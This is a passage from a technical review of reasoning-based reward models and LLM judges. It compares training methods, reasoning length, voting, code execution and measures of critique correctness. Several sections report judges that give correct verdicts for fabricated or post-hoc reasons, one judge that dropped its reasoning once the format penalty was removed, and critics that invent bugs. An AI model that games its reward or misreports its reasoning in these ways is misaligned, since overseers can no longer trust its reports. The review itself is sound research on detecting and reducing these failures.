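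Graded rewards worked less well in Think-J. Huang and colleagues asked the judge to state the strength of its preference from 1 to 3 and rewarded it for matching the label. This raised the 32B judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 89.5% to 90.5%, but lowered the 8B judge's from 84.1% to 81.3%. A reward based on the gap between two numerical scores lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 85.3% to 82.0%, and the judge increasingly gave extreme scores. Both projects tuned their rewards on the benchmarks they report, so the evidence for any particular formula is weak.

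*JudgeLRM* also argues that supervised fine-tuning helps least where judging requires reasoning. Chen and colleagues divided PandaLM into five categories and had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how much reasoning each comparison needed. Comparisons rated 5 or higher counted as needing reasoning.

| Category | Share needing reasoning | F1 gain from fine-tuning | Further gain with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
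| Office software | 6.7% | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| Everyday life | 24.2% | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 5.6 | 4.5 |

The share needing reasoning accounts for 95% of the variation between categories for GRPO and 53% for fine-tuning. With only five categories, chance would produce a relationship as strong as the one for fine-tuning about one time in six.

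The ratings are doubtful. In one published example, the rater compared two proposed solutions, 2 and 0, to the equation $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$. It rated the need for reasoning 3 out of 10, which counts as not needing it, and gave 2 as the correct answer. Substituting 2 into the left side gives −20, and the only real solution is 4.

The fine-tuned judge also gave its scores before explaining them, so it could not use its explanation to decide. The results show that a judge that reasons before its verdict and is trained with GRPO beats one that does neither, but not that supervised fine-tuning fails to teach reasoning.

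### Three training methods on one 4B judge

Raychev and colleagues compared training methods more directly, since their 4B story judge reasoned before giving its verdict whichever method they used. GRPO raised its agreement with the 32B reference judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. Agreement reached 64.7% with distillation from an untrained 32B model and 60.7% with filtered fine-tuning.

GRPO's lead of 18.5 points over distillation is far larger than any difference between the two in RM-R1 or Think-J. The source of the labels probably explains much of the gap. The reference judge that supplied them was trained on Reddit votes on stories, and agreed with those votes on 79% of unseen pairs. An untrained 32B model wasn't trained on those preferences, so a smaller judge can learn little about them from its reasoning. In RM-R1, by contrast, the teachers' judgements all ended in the labelled verdict. GRPO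 corrects the judge on every pair where its samples disagree, so the judge can learn the reference judge's preferences by trial and error. The 83.2% is therefore better evidence of how well GRPO can fit a small judge to a particular set of preferences than of how well the judge would detect errors in a proof.

In a separate run with a judge of the same size, accuracy rose quickly, from 59.7% to 64.5% after 100 steps, 71.5% after 200 and 82.3% after 300. Each step used 16 prompts with eight judgements apiece, so the whole run took about 4,800 prompts and 38,400 judgements. Accuracy rose fastest between steps 200 and 250, gaining 7.7 points to reach 79.2%. The judge from step 250 was less accurate than the final one but more useful as a reward for training a policy.

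## How much the written reasoning adds to accuracy

A trained judge that reasons can beat an untrained judge that gives only a verdict, both because it has learned from labelled judgements and because it writes its reasoning before giving a verdict. Many headline gains combine these effects. Separating them requires comparing four versions of the same model, trained and untrained, each with and without reasoning.

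### Four versions of one 8B judge

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, built all four from Qwen3-8B, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The training and test labels came from a reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. They trained the direct-verdict judge by supervised fine-tuning on the verdicts alone. They fine-tuned the reasoning judge on the reference judge's reasoning as well, then trained it further with GRPO. The table shows how often, in per cent, each pairwise judge chose the same answer as the reference judge.

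| Qwen3-8B | Verdict only | Reasoning first | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.8 | 85.0 | 5.2 |
| Trained | 90.0 | 94.8 | 4.8 |
| Gain from training | 10.2 | 9.8 | |

Training improved accuracy about twice as much as reasoning did, and each helped about as much with the other as without it. Reasoning removed nearly half of the trained judge's errors (from 10.0% to 5.2%) but only a quarter of the untrained judge's (from 20.2% to 15.0%).

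With pointwise scoring, training narrowed the gap considerably. Here each judge scores an answer from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues measure agreement with the reference judge by Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between scores picked at random. If $D_o$ is 1 and $D_e$ is 8, alpha is 0.875. The paper multiplies alpha by 100, so 100 means identical scores and 0 means agreement at chance level. These figures are not percentages of correct verdicts.

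A 14B direct-verdict judge rose from 41.7 to 87.8 with training, close to the 89.3 of a trained 8B judge that reasons. This is probably because much of the agreement depends on using the scale as the reference judge does, such as knowing what separates a 6 from a 7, and a judge can learn that from scores alone. This explanation doesn't apply to pairwise judging, which has no scale to learn.

For each instruction, Liu and colleagues also gave the 14B direct-verdict judge a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) that the reference judge had written. Rubrics raised the untrained judge's score from 41.7 to 60.9, but the trained judge's only from 87.8 to 89.7. Training on labels could also teach the judge most of what the rubrics supplied.

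### Longer reasoning, and whose reasoning it is

The same researchers tested the effect of length by training three 8B pointwise judges on reasoning that the reference judge had written at low, medium and high effort.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement (alpha × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Each step makes the reasoning nearly five times as long. The first adds 6.1 points and the second 3.4. The low-effort judge had fewer training examples (125,000 against about 165,000) because Liu and colleagues dropped those where the reference judge's short and long reasoning led to different scores. It still scored about 8 points below the 14B judge that writes nothing. A sentence or two of reasoning may therefore be worse than none, although the difference in model size must explain some of the gap.

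The reasoning judges also had the advantage of training on the reference judge's explanations of how it reached its scores. Without that stage, GRPO brought an 8B judge to 86.0 instead of 89.3 and a 4B judge to 85.1 instead of 85.9. (The 8B figure matches the medium-effort judge's to two decimal places, so one of them may be a copying error.) When a judge had first trained on those explanations, GRPO mostly fixed its formatting, cutting the share of unusable outputs, such as text that never stopped, from between 5% and 10% to under 1%. The explanations probably also account for some of the 4.8 points that reasoning added to the trained pairwise judge, since the direct-verdict judge never saw them.

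In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single Qwen3 model to judge both with and without written reasoning, using the same 20,000 preference pairs and no reasoning from a teacher. The model first learned to answer "A" or "B" with its first token, using a Bradley–Terry loss. It then learned, through GRPO, to reason before its verdict whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt. The second stage barely changed the accuracy of the quick verdicts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

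| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, verdict only | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 |
| 4B, reasoning | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 |
| 8B, verdict only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| 8B, reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

Reasoning added between 2.4 and 7.9 points, in line with the 5 points that Liu and colleagues measured. The comparison slightly favours reasoning because it had its own training stage. The paper appears to count the two orders of each JudgeBench pair separately, since it reports 700 judgements for 350 pairs. Those scores are therefore not comparable with J1's position-consistent 42.0%, which the paper lists in the same column.

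These net gains combine many changes in both directions, with some judgments becoming right and others becoming wrong. For the 8B judge, Wu and colleagues counted how often only one of the two modes was right.

| Benchmark | Right only with reasoning | Right only without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| RM-Bench | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| JudgeBench | 25.7% | 18.1% |

On JudgeBench, reasoning changed whether the verdict was right in 44% of cases, for a net gain of under 8 points. Many of these changes are probably due to chance. If the judge is guessing both with and without reasoning, the two verdicts will disagree half the time, and each will be right equally often. But reasoning may also have caused some errors by leading the judge to abandon a correct initial judgment.

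### Against scalar models with more data

The strongest scalar reward models were trained on far more preference data than most reasoning judges, so comparing them is less controlled. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compiles published scores for both kinds of model and adds its own judge, Branch-and-Rethink, which reasons in two passes.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
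|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| JudgeLRM, 7B | Reasoning | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.1 |
| RM-R1, 14B | Reasoning | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 8B | Reasoning | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 14B | Reasoning | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 |

The 70B scalar model leads on RewardBench but trails the 14B reasoning judge by 15 points on RM-Bench. Wu and colleagues report 73.8% for the same scalar model on RM-Bench, which would make the gap 12 points. LatentRM's advantage over a scalar model was also largest on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer.

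Jiao and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings clear gains only above 14 billion parameters, because 7B reasoning judges such as JudgeLRM score below even weak scalar models. Their own 8B judge is a counterexample, averaging 82.6% across the three benchmarks and beating every scalar model they list. They built it on Qwen3, a newer model family than the one behind JudgeLRM and RM-R1, which suggests that the starting model and the training matter more than a size threshold.

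A newer scalar model closes most of the gap. Skywork-Reward-V2 also starts from Qwen3-8B, and according to Wu and colleagues it trained on about 20 million annotated examples, a thousand times as many as their own judge. It scores 93.7% on RewardBench, 82.6% on RM-Bench and 73.4% on JudgeBench. Its average of 83.2% is one point below their 8B judge's average with reasoning, though the reasoning judge still leads by 5.6 points on RM-Bench. In 2024, Ye and colleagues had found the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the benefit of critiques fading as the number of preference pairs grew. Reasoning seems to partly substitute for labels, which is valuable when labels are scarce.

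### Stories and very small models

Reasoning has lowered accuracy in judging creative writing. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts and tested them on 2,480 newer pairs. In each pair, the better story is the one with clearly more upvotes, even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them. The researchers also removed pairs until the better story was equally often the shorter or the longer one.

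An 8B scalar model agreed with the readers on 78% of pairs, and a 7B direct-verdict judge did almost as well. When the judges learned to write reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no training on stories, scored 73%. Larger reasoning judges reached only 74%.

Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise when a judge assesses a narrative. Another possible explanation is that the judges were copying reasoning from GPT-4.1, a model that was not very good at predicting these readers' preferences, since even the leading untrained models agreed with readers only about 70% of the time. Raychev and colleagues' story judge, which also reasons, did far better when trained with GRPO than when trained to copy a larger model's reasoning. This suggests that the problem is copied reasoning about taste more than reasoning itself, although that judge learned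 a reference judge's preferences rather than readers' votes.

A very small model can also score well on an easy benchmark without writing anything. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a 400-million-parameter model that fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. The prompt contains both answers and ends with "The better option is choice" and a blank. Three specialist models, for chat, reasoning and safety, together scored 86.4% on RewardBench. The reasoning specialist got 91.2%, slightly more than a 70B scalar model's 90.6%.

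The setup made this easier than it sounds. Each specialist handles only its own category, and a single model trained on all three scored just 75.6%. The models are also given both answers at once, whereas RewardBench normally has a reward model score each answer alone. Wu and colleagues point out that in the mathematics pairs, the right solution often puts its result in a box while the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A model that learned this cue could score highly without following the mathematics.

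General-purpose models of about this size do worse on harder tests. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) cites a 41% drop in performance on RewardBench 2 for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. It attributes the drop to small models being better at generating text than at judging it.

### Several judgements instead of one

A judge that writes critiques can also use more computation on each decision. The simplest way is to sample several critiques and average their scores or take a majority vote.

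Majority voting amplifies whichever answer a judge already favors. If a judge gets a pair right in 60% of its samples, a majority vote over 32 independent samples, with ties broken at random, will be right about 87% of the time. If it gets the pair right in only 40% of its samples, the vote will be right about 13% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy only if the judge favors the right answer on more of its uncertain pairs than it favors the wrong one.

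Ankner and colleagues found that averaging the scores from several critiques raised CLoud's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning tasks by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. GenRM-CoT averages 32 checks by default, so its results already include whatever averaging adds. The DPO judge that Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback gained 3.4 points on RewardBench from 32 votes.

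Whitehouse and colleagues report the accuracy of J1 and DeepSeek-GRM with one judgement and with 32. DeepSeek-GRM uses a second model to rate the judgements and guide which of them count, rather than taking a plain vote. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | Its competition mathematics part | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8B | 59.2 → 61.9 | 70.0 → 76.6 | 60.3 → 60.6 |
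| J1, 70B | 72.9 → 73.7 | 86.0 → 88.1 | 66.3 → 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 59.8 → 63.2 | 68.8 → 70.0 | 64.7 → 67.2 |

J1 gained most on mathematics, where an error in one sample is unlikely to recur in most of the others. It gained almost nothing on human preferences. If the judge's criteria differ from those of the human voters, more samples only repeat the judge's view. DeepSeek-GRM's gain came mainly from questions about following precise instructions, where its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 70.4%. It is unclear how much the second model contributed, because there is no figure for a plain vote.

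### A second look

Branch-and-Rethink uses the extra computation for one longer judgement. In the first pass, the judge chooses an average of 2.5 criteria from a fixed list of nine, which includes factual accuracy and safety, and notes possible problems in each answer. In the second pass, it rereads the answers with those notes, checks the suspected problems and gives its verdict. GRPO gives both passes the same reward, which depends only on the final verdict and the format.

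When Jiao and colleagues trained the 14B judge without the second pass, it lost 3.7 points on RMB because it gave too much weight to small flaws it had noticed on its first reading. Replacing the first pass's notes with a general request to reconsider lowered the score by up to 2.8 points. Accuracy peaked at two passes and declined with three or four. The researchers suspect that further rereading leads the judge to invent errors, but they did not check the critiques for this.

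In another test, they removed the penalty for ignoring the format, and the judge learned to skip the reasoning and output only its answer. Rewarding correct verdicts is therefore not enough by itself to keep a judge writing out its reasoning. Skipping the reasoning was easier to learn, but it lowered final accuracy.

### Running code

Writing more text does not help a judge much with tasks such as counting letters, which language models do badly. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIR-Judge, which can write short Python programs, run them and read the output before giving its verdict.

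One example prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 in the first response and 60 in the second, but found lower-case letters in the second, so the judge chose the first. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted sentence by sentence without a program and arrived at 23 and 20, though its own numbers for the first response add up to 26. It then chose the second response because it wrongly treated 20 as more than 23.

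Training uses a variant of GRPO on about 26,000 preference pairs. A correct verdict gets the full reward of 1 only if the format is right and the code runs without errors, in at most three calls. A correct verdict that misses any of these conditions gets 0.1, and a wrong verdict gets 0. On safety and general chat prompts, the judge gets the full reward only if it runs no code, which teaches it to recognize when code doesn't help.

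The table shows pairwise accuracy in per cent for judges built from Qwen3-8B. The trained judge is the version that learned without a teacher, by alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on its own best judgements.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, text only | 65.5 | 80.2 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| Untrained, with code | 65.7 | 85.2 | 60.8 | 56.0 |
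| Trained, with code | 75.7 | 94.0 | 80.8 | 58.5 |

Access to code did little for the untrained judge overall. On IFBench, another test of instruction following, it lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 52.5%. After training, the judge with code was 22 points more accurate than the untrained text-only judge on precise instructions, which a program can check by, for example, counting words. Accuracy on graduate science barely changed, because running code doesn't supply missing facts about subjects like chemistry.

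To separate the effect of code from that of training, which the table does not do, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code switched off. The judge with code did better on reasoning and instruction following, but the text-only judge did slightly better on RM-Bench's chat and safety questions.

### Reasoning only on uncertain pairs

Written reasoning makes judging much slower. On two H100 chips, Jiao and colleagues timed a 7B scalar model at 0.015 seconds per judgement and their own 8B reasoning judge at 9.5 seconds, over 600 times as long. Because a quick verdict is often right, some judges now write out reasoning only when that verdict seems uncertain.

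*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes E-GRM, a system that measures uncertainty by disagreement among quick answers. It samples five answers with different settings. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and a small separate model scores them and picks the best.

On MATH, where 58% of problems needed no long reasoning, the paper claims a 62% cut in response time and a 49% cut in computation, but its own table shows smaller savings. Time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, or 35%, and computation fell from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations, or 33%. The 49% figure comes from dividing the computation saved by 15.7 rather than 23.4. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.4%, which would mean that reasoning about easy problems lowers accuracy. This result needs confirmation, because the paper reports exactly 78.4%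 for a 7B model on MATH, for a 14B model on MATH and for a separate set of 500 problems.

The judge from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* needs no extra samples because its confidence is measured from the probabilities it assigns to possible first tokens. One measure is the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B". If they are 0.55 and 0.43, the gap is only 0.12, which indicates low confidence. The other measure falls when tokens other than "A" and "B" become more likely. The judge writes out its reasoning only if both measures are below their averages for training pairs that it judged correctly. The table shows the results for the 8B judge.

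| Benchmark | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning when uncertain | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% | 9.5% |

Letting the judge skip the written reasoning when it is confident hardly changes accuracy and reduces token use by 22.5% on average. The savings are smallest on JudgeBench, where the judge is rarely confident. Across the three benchmarks, it skipped the reasoning in 5,687 of 14,632 cases and was wrong in 214 of those.

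Selecting better between the judge's two modes could in principle raise accuracy as well as reduce computation. A judge that always used the correct mode when the two disagreed would score 98.9% on RewardBench, 92.2% on RM-Bench and 90.3% on JudgeBench. No method could reach those figures in practice, because they include every case in which either mode was right by luck.

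## Whether the critiques themselves are correct

A judge can pick the better answer but give false reasons for its choice. This happens easily when there are only two answers to choose from, and training on verdicts alone then reinforces the false reasons.

Mathematics problems have far more possible answers than the two in a pairwise comparison, so faulty working seldom leads to the right one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models very rarely combined a right answer with invalid working on competition mathematics. On HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compare two answers and explain their preference, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7B version of RM-R1.

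Whether a critique is correct matters most when a person relies on it to find a flaw. Suppose a judge correctly prefers one of two long programs but says the other's bug is on line 40, when it is on line 210. A programmer who trusts the critique wastes time on line 40 and may never look at line 210. If the work is too long for a person to check unaided, a misleading critique can be worse than no critique at all.

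### Matching a critique to human points

The usual way to measure a critique is to compare it with one that a person wrote about the same answers. A language model splits both into separate points and matches those that say the same thing. If the judge makes $a$ claims, the person makes $h$ points and $M$ of them match, precision is $M/a$, recall is $M/h$, and their harmonic mean is

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a+h}.$$

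With 4 claims from the judge, 5 human points and 3 matches, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. If the judge adds 6 claims that match nothing, recall stays at 0.60 but F1 falls to 6/15, or 0.40.

F1 measures agreement with an annotator, which isn't quite the same as correctness. A critique that finds a real bug the annotator missed gets a lower score for it. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a critique is bad than a high score is that it's good.

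*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses recall instead and calls it rationale consistency. Each claim can match only one human point, so a vague remark can't cover several. The paper limits every model to the same number of reasons so that none can raise its recall by writing more.

One of their examples asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100. The annotators preferred the second answer. They said that the first omits the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and that the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second answer. o3's critique included three of the annotators' four points. o3-mini's included none of them, and instead listed as strengths the emoji, the labels and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters. The annotators'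 point about length is also open to dispute, because the first ad has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them.

Language models do most of this measuring. For rationale consistency, GPT-5 split the human critiques into points, and the researchers inspected 93 of the results. A Qwen model then matched the points. When DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead, the scores of the judges under test were almost the same ($R^2$ = 0.983). This shows that the two models agree, but people might match the points differently.

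*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares models with people on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled as correct or incorrect. Asked directly whether each critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 36 and GPT-5-mini on 24. When the models instead compared each critique's core arguments with a human critique, using F1, agreement rose to 45 and 42. Having a human critique to compare with clearly helps, but the sample is small. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers went on to use in training, scored 42 out of 49, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 93%.

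### What training on verdicts does to the reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that even the best of 19 recent models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 on this measure, though the two chose the preferred answer about equally often.

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. They call being right for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that elsewhere in AI safety usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals.

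Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with Qwen3 judges in *R-Align*. They used reinforcement learning to train one version on verdicts alone. A second version earned a reward only if its verdict was right and its reasons matched a reference explanation. The table shows the percentage of right verdicts whose reasons did not match the reference.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
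|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |
| 14B, untrained | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

Verdict-only training made the 14B judge's reasons clearly worse but hardly changed the 8B judge's. Rewarding the reasons improved them for both judges, with smaller gains in verdict accuracy. On HelpSteer3, the 14B judge's verdict accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 75.5% after verdict-only training.

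The percentages depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. For HelpSteer3 it drew on human reviews, but for the other two datasets it had only the label. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest mismatch rate on HelpSteer3, 5.6% compared with 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning, but it was grading its own reasons against explanations it had written. The differences between training methods are more trustworthy, because the same grader assessed every version.

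### Rewarding the right reasons

The simplest remedy is to have the judge copy human reasons. For *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked each sentence of an answer against its source documents, decided whether it was true and explained why. In one example, the answer says that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949, and the source says that the novel was published in 1949. The source is right, but the answer is wrong because he wrote it in 1948. An "incorrect" label without an explanation could teach the judge to distrust the source.

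Including the explanations in fine-tuning raised F1 for detecting false sentences only from 0.324 to 0.338. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone then lowered it.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewards a judge for giving reasons that match points made by humans. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance. If its verdict is wrong, the reward is zero. If its verdict is right, the reward is the list's average precision, which is the sum of the precision at each position where a reason matches, divided by the number of human points. For example, a judge might give four reasons, three of which match, when there are five human points. If the non-matching reason comes third, the reward is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/5 = 0.55. If it comes first, the reward is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/5 = 0.38.

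Replacing verdict-only GRPO with this method, while keeping the rest of the training the same, raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14B judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30B one. On RM-Bench the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. Part of the improvement may come from the extra information in human reasons.

Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 reached 0.37, well above the scores of both the untrained judge and the judge trained on verdicts. On creative writing it reached 0.25, barely above the untrained judge's 0.24, so outside the training domain the reward mostly prevented a decline in consistency. Rewarding the reasons without the verdict failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

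RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, gives the judge a reward of 1 for a right verdict and a bonus if its critique's F1 with the human critique exceeds 0.5. The critique with three matches above would earn the bonus. With two matches, its F1 would be 0.44, too low for the bonus. Most preference data have no human critiques, so a second model, MetaRM, predicts the reward for pairs without one. MetaRM keeps training alongside the judge because a frozen version became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

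Adding the critique reward raised a 7B judge's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores.) Rewarding critiques only on the pairs that had human-written critiques worked worse than not rewarding critiques at all, perhaps because the judge was then trained on two conflicting standards.

DeCert, which selects training judgements by the quality of their reasoning, needs no human critiques. Sun and colleagues tested whether its critiques follow the evidence by editing one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fault. For Llama-3.1-8B, DeCert raised the share of critiques that reflected the edit from 64.5% to 88.9%. The share repeating a claim that the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. Sun and colleagues caution that a critique can describe the evidence well without being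 the real basis for the verdict.

### EnGRICH

MetaRM reduces a human critique to one number. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of it by training a Meta-Critic, which lists the points a good critique of a particular pair should make. The Meta-Critic's two parts, a rubric writer and a checker, use the same base model as the judge.

1. Qwen3.7-Max, a larger model, extracts the main points from human critiques of 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. The rubric writer learns to produce such lists from the prompt and the two answers alone.
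2. The checker learns to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in a critique, using Qwen3.7-Max's marks as examples.
3. GRPO trains the judge on those pairs and 48,000 others that have only preference labels. A right verdict earns 1 plus a bonus for the critique, and a wrong one earns 0.
4. If all the judgements of a pair are wrong, the judge revises one of them with the help of the rubric and the checker's marks, but without seeing the right verdict. If the revision succeeds, it replaces the original, so the pair still provides a training signal.
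5. The rubric writer also keeps training. It earns more when its rubrics give higher scores to critiques with right verdicts than to those with wrong ones. On the 12,000 pairs, its scores should also rank critiques as the human points do.

The bonus is proportional to

$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e},$$

where $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With three of five points matched, the value is 0.75 if the other two are missing and 0.60 if the critique gets them wrong. Only points in the rubric count, so inventing an error about something else costs the judge nothing.

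After training, the judge works without the Meta-Critic. Li and colleagues compared it with judges trained by other methods from the same base models. The table shows their average percentage accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuning on human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| GRPO on verdicts | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| GRPO with rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
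| RM-NLHF | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat verdict-only GRPO by about 3 points with both models. The other two methods that reward critiques brought almost no gain here, although rationale consistency was at a disadvantage because it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the 12B judge. In the next table, critique F1 measures agreement with human critiques on HelpSteer3, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts whose core arguments agreed poorly with the human critique.

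| Version | Average accuracy | Critique F1 | Poor critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 70.3% | 19.4 | 17.1% |
| No bonus for the critique | 68.2% | 15.0 | 25.8% |
| No revision of failed judgements | 69.3% | 18.2 | 19.9% |
| Rubric writer frozen after step 1 | 66.7% | 16.4 | 23.0% |
| Meta-Critic used only on the 12,000 pairs | 67.4% | 17.4 | 22.1% |

The bonus improved critique quality the most. The judge was more accurate than with verdict-only GRPO only when the Meta-Critic kept learning and also covered the pairs without human critiques. This fits RM-NLHF's failure when it rewarded critiques on only part of the data.

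GPT-5.5 scored the critiques on two measures that are hard to reconcile. It rated 17% of them as poor, meaning their agreement with the human critique was at most 0.5. If the other 83% had all scored above 0.5 on F1, the average F1 would have been over 41 out of 100, not 19. GPT-5.5 must therefore have matched points much more loosely for one measure than for the other. The ranking of the versions is more informative than either set of numbers.

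### Whether a critique helps its reader

A more practical test is whether people do better work after reading the critique. OpenAI tried this early in *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), in which William Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT. For its training, contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. Annotators preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that models had made themselves. The critics also invented problems, but people working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones.

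In newer tests, the critique's reader is usually another model. In the RM-NLHF experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers using only the changes that a critique called for. On HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, 82.3% of programs passed their tests with critiques from the verdict-only judge, compared with 87.2% with critiques from RM-NLHF. On MATH-500, the figures were 67.0% and 68.4%. RM-NLHF had selected the answers to revise in both cases, so the difference comes from the critiques.

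*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic using the revisions that result from its feedback. The critic, built from Qwen3-8B, writes four critiques of an answer without giving a verdict, and the model that wrote the answer revises it once for each critique. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, then reads the instruction, answer, critique and revision. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique found a real weakness, the revision followed the critique and that aspect of the answer improved. GRPO uses these scores as rewards.

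A final answer can improve without useful feedback, because a second draft is often better than the first. Kim and colleagues measured this on WritingBench, where first drafts averaged 72.33.

| Feedback given for the revision | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 73.34 | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different answer | 72.88 | 0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B's critique | 73.82 | 1.49 |
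| 8B critic rewarded only for critique quality | 74.23 | 1.90 |
| 8B critic rewarded only for a better revision | 74.44 | 2.11 |
| 8B critic with the full reward | 75.11 | 2.78 |

About a third of the best critic's gain would have come from revising with no feedback. The shuffled critiques show that the rest depends on what the critique says about that specific answer. In a separate comparison of untrained models, gpt-oss-120B rated larger critics' feedback more highly, but the revisions based on it were hardly better. A high rating for a critique read by itself is therefore weak evidence that the critique helps.

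In the full method, the writing model also learns to prefer its improved revisions over its first drafts, and the critic then adapts to the improved writer. After three rounds, the writer scored 76.72 without feedback, compared with 75.96 when the critic was trained only once.

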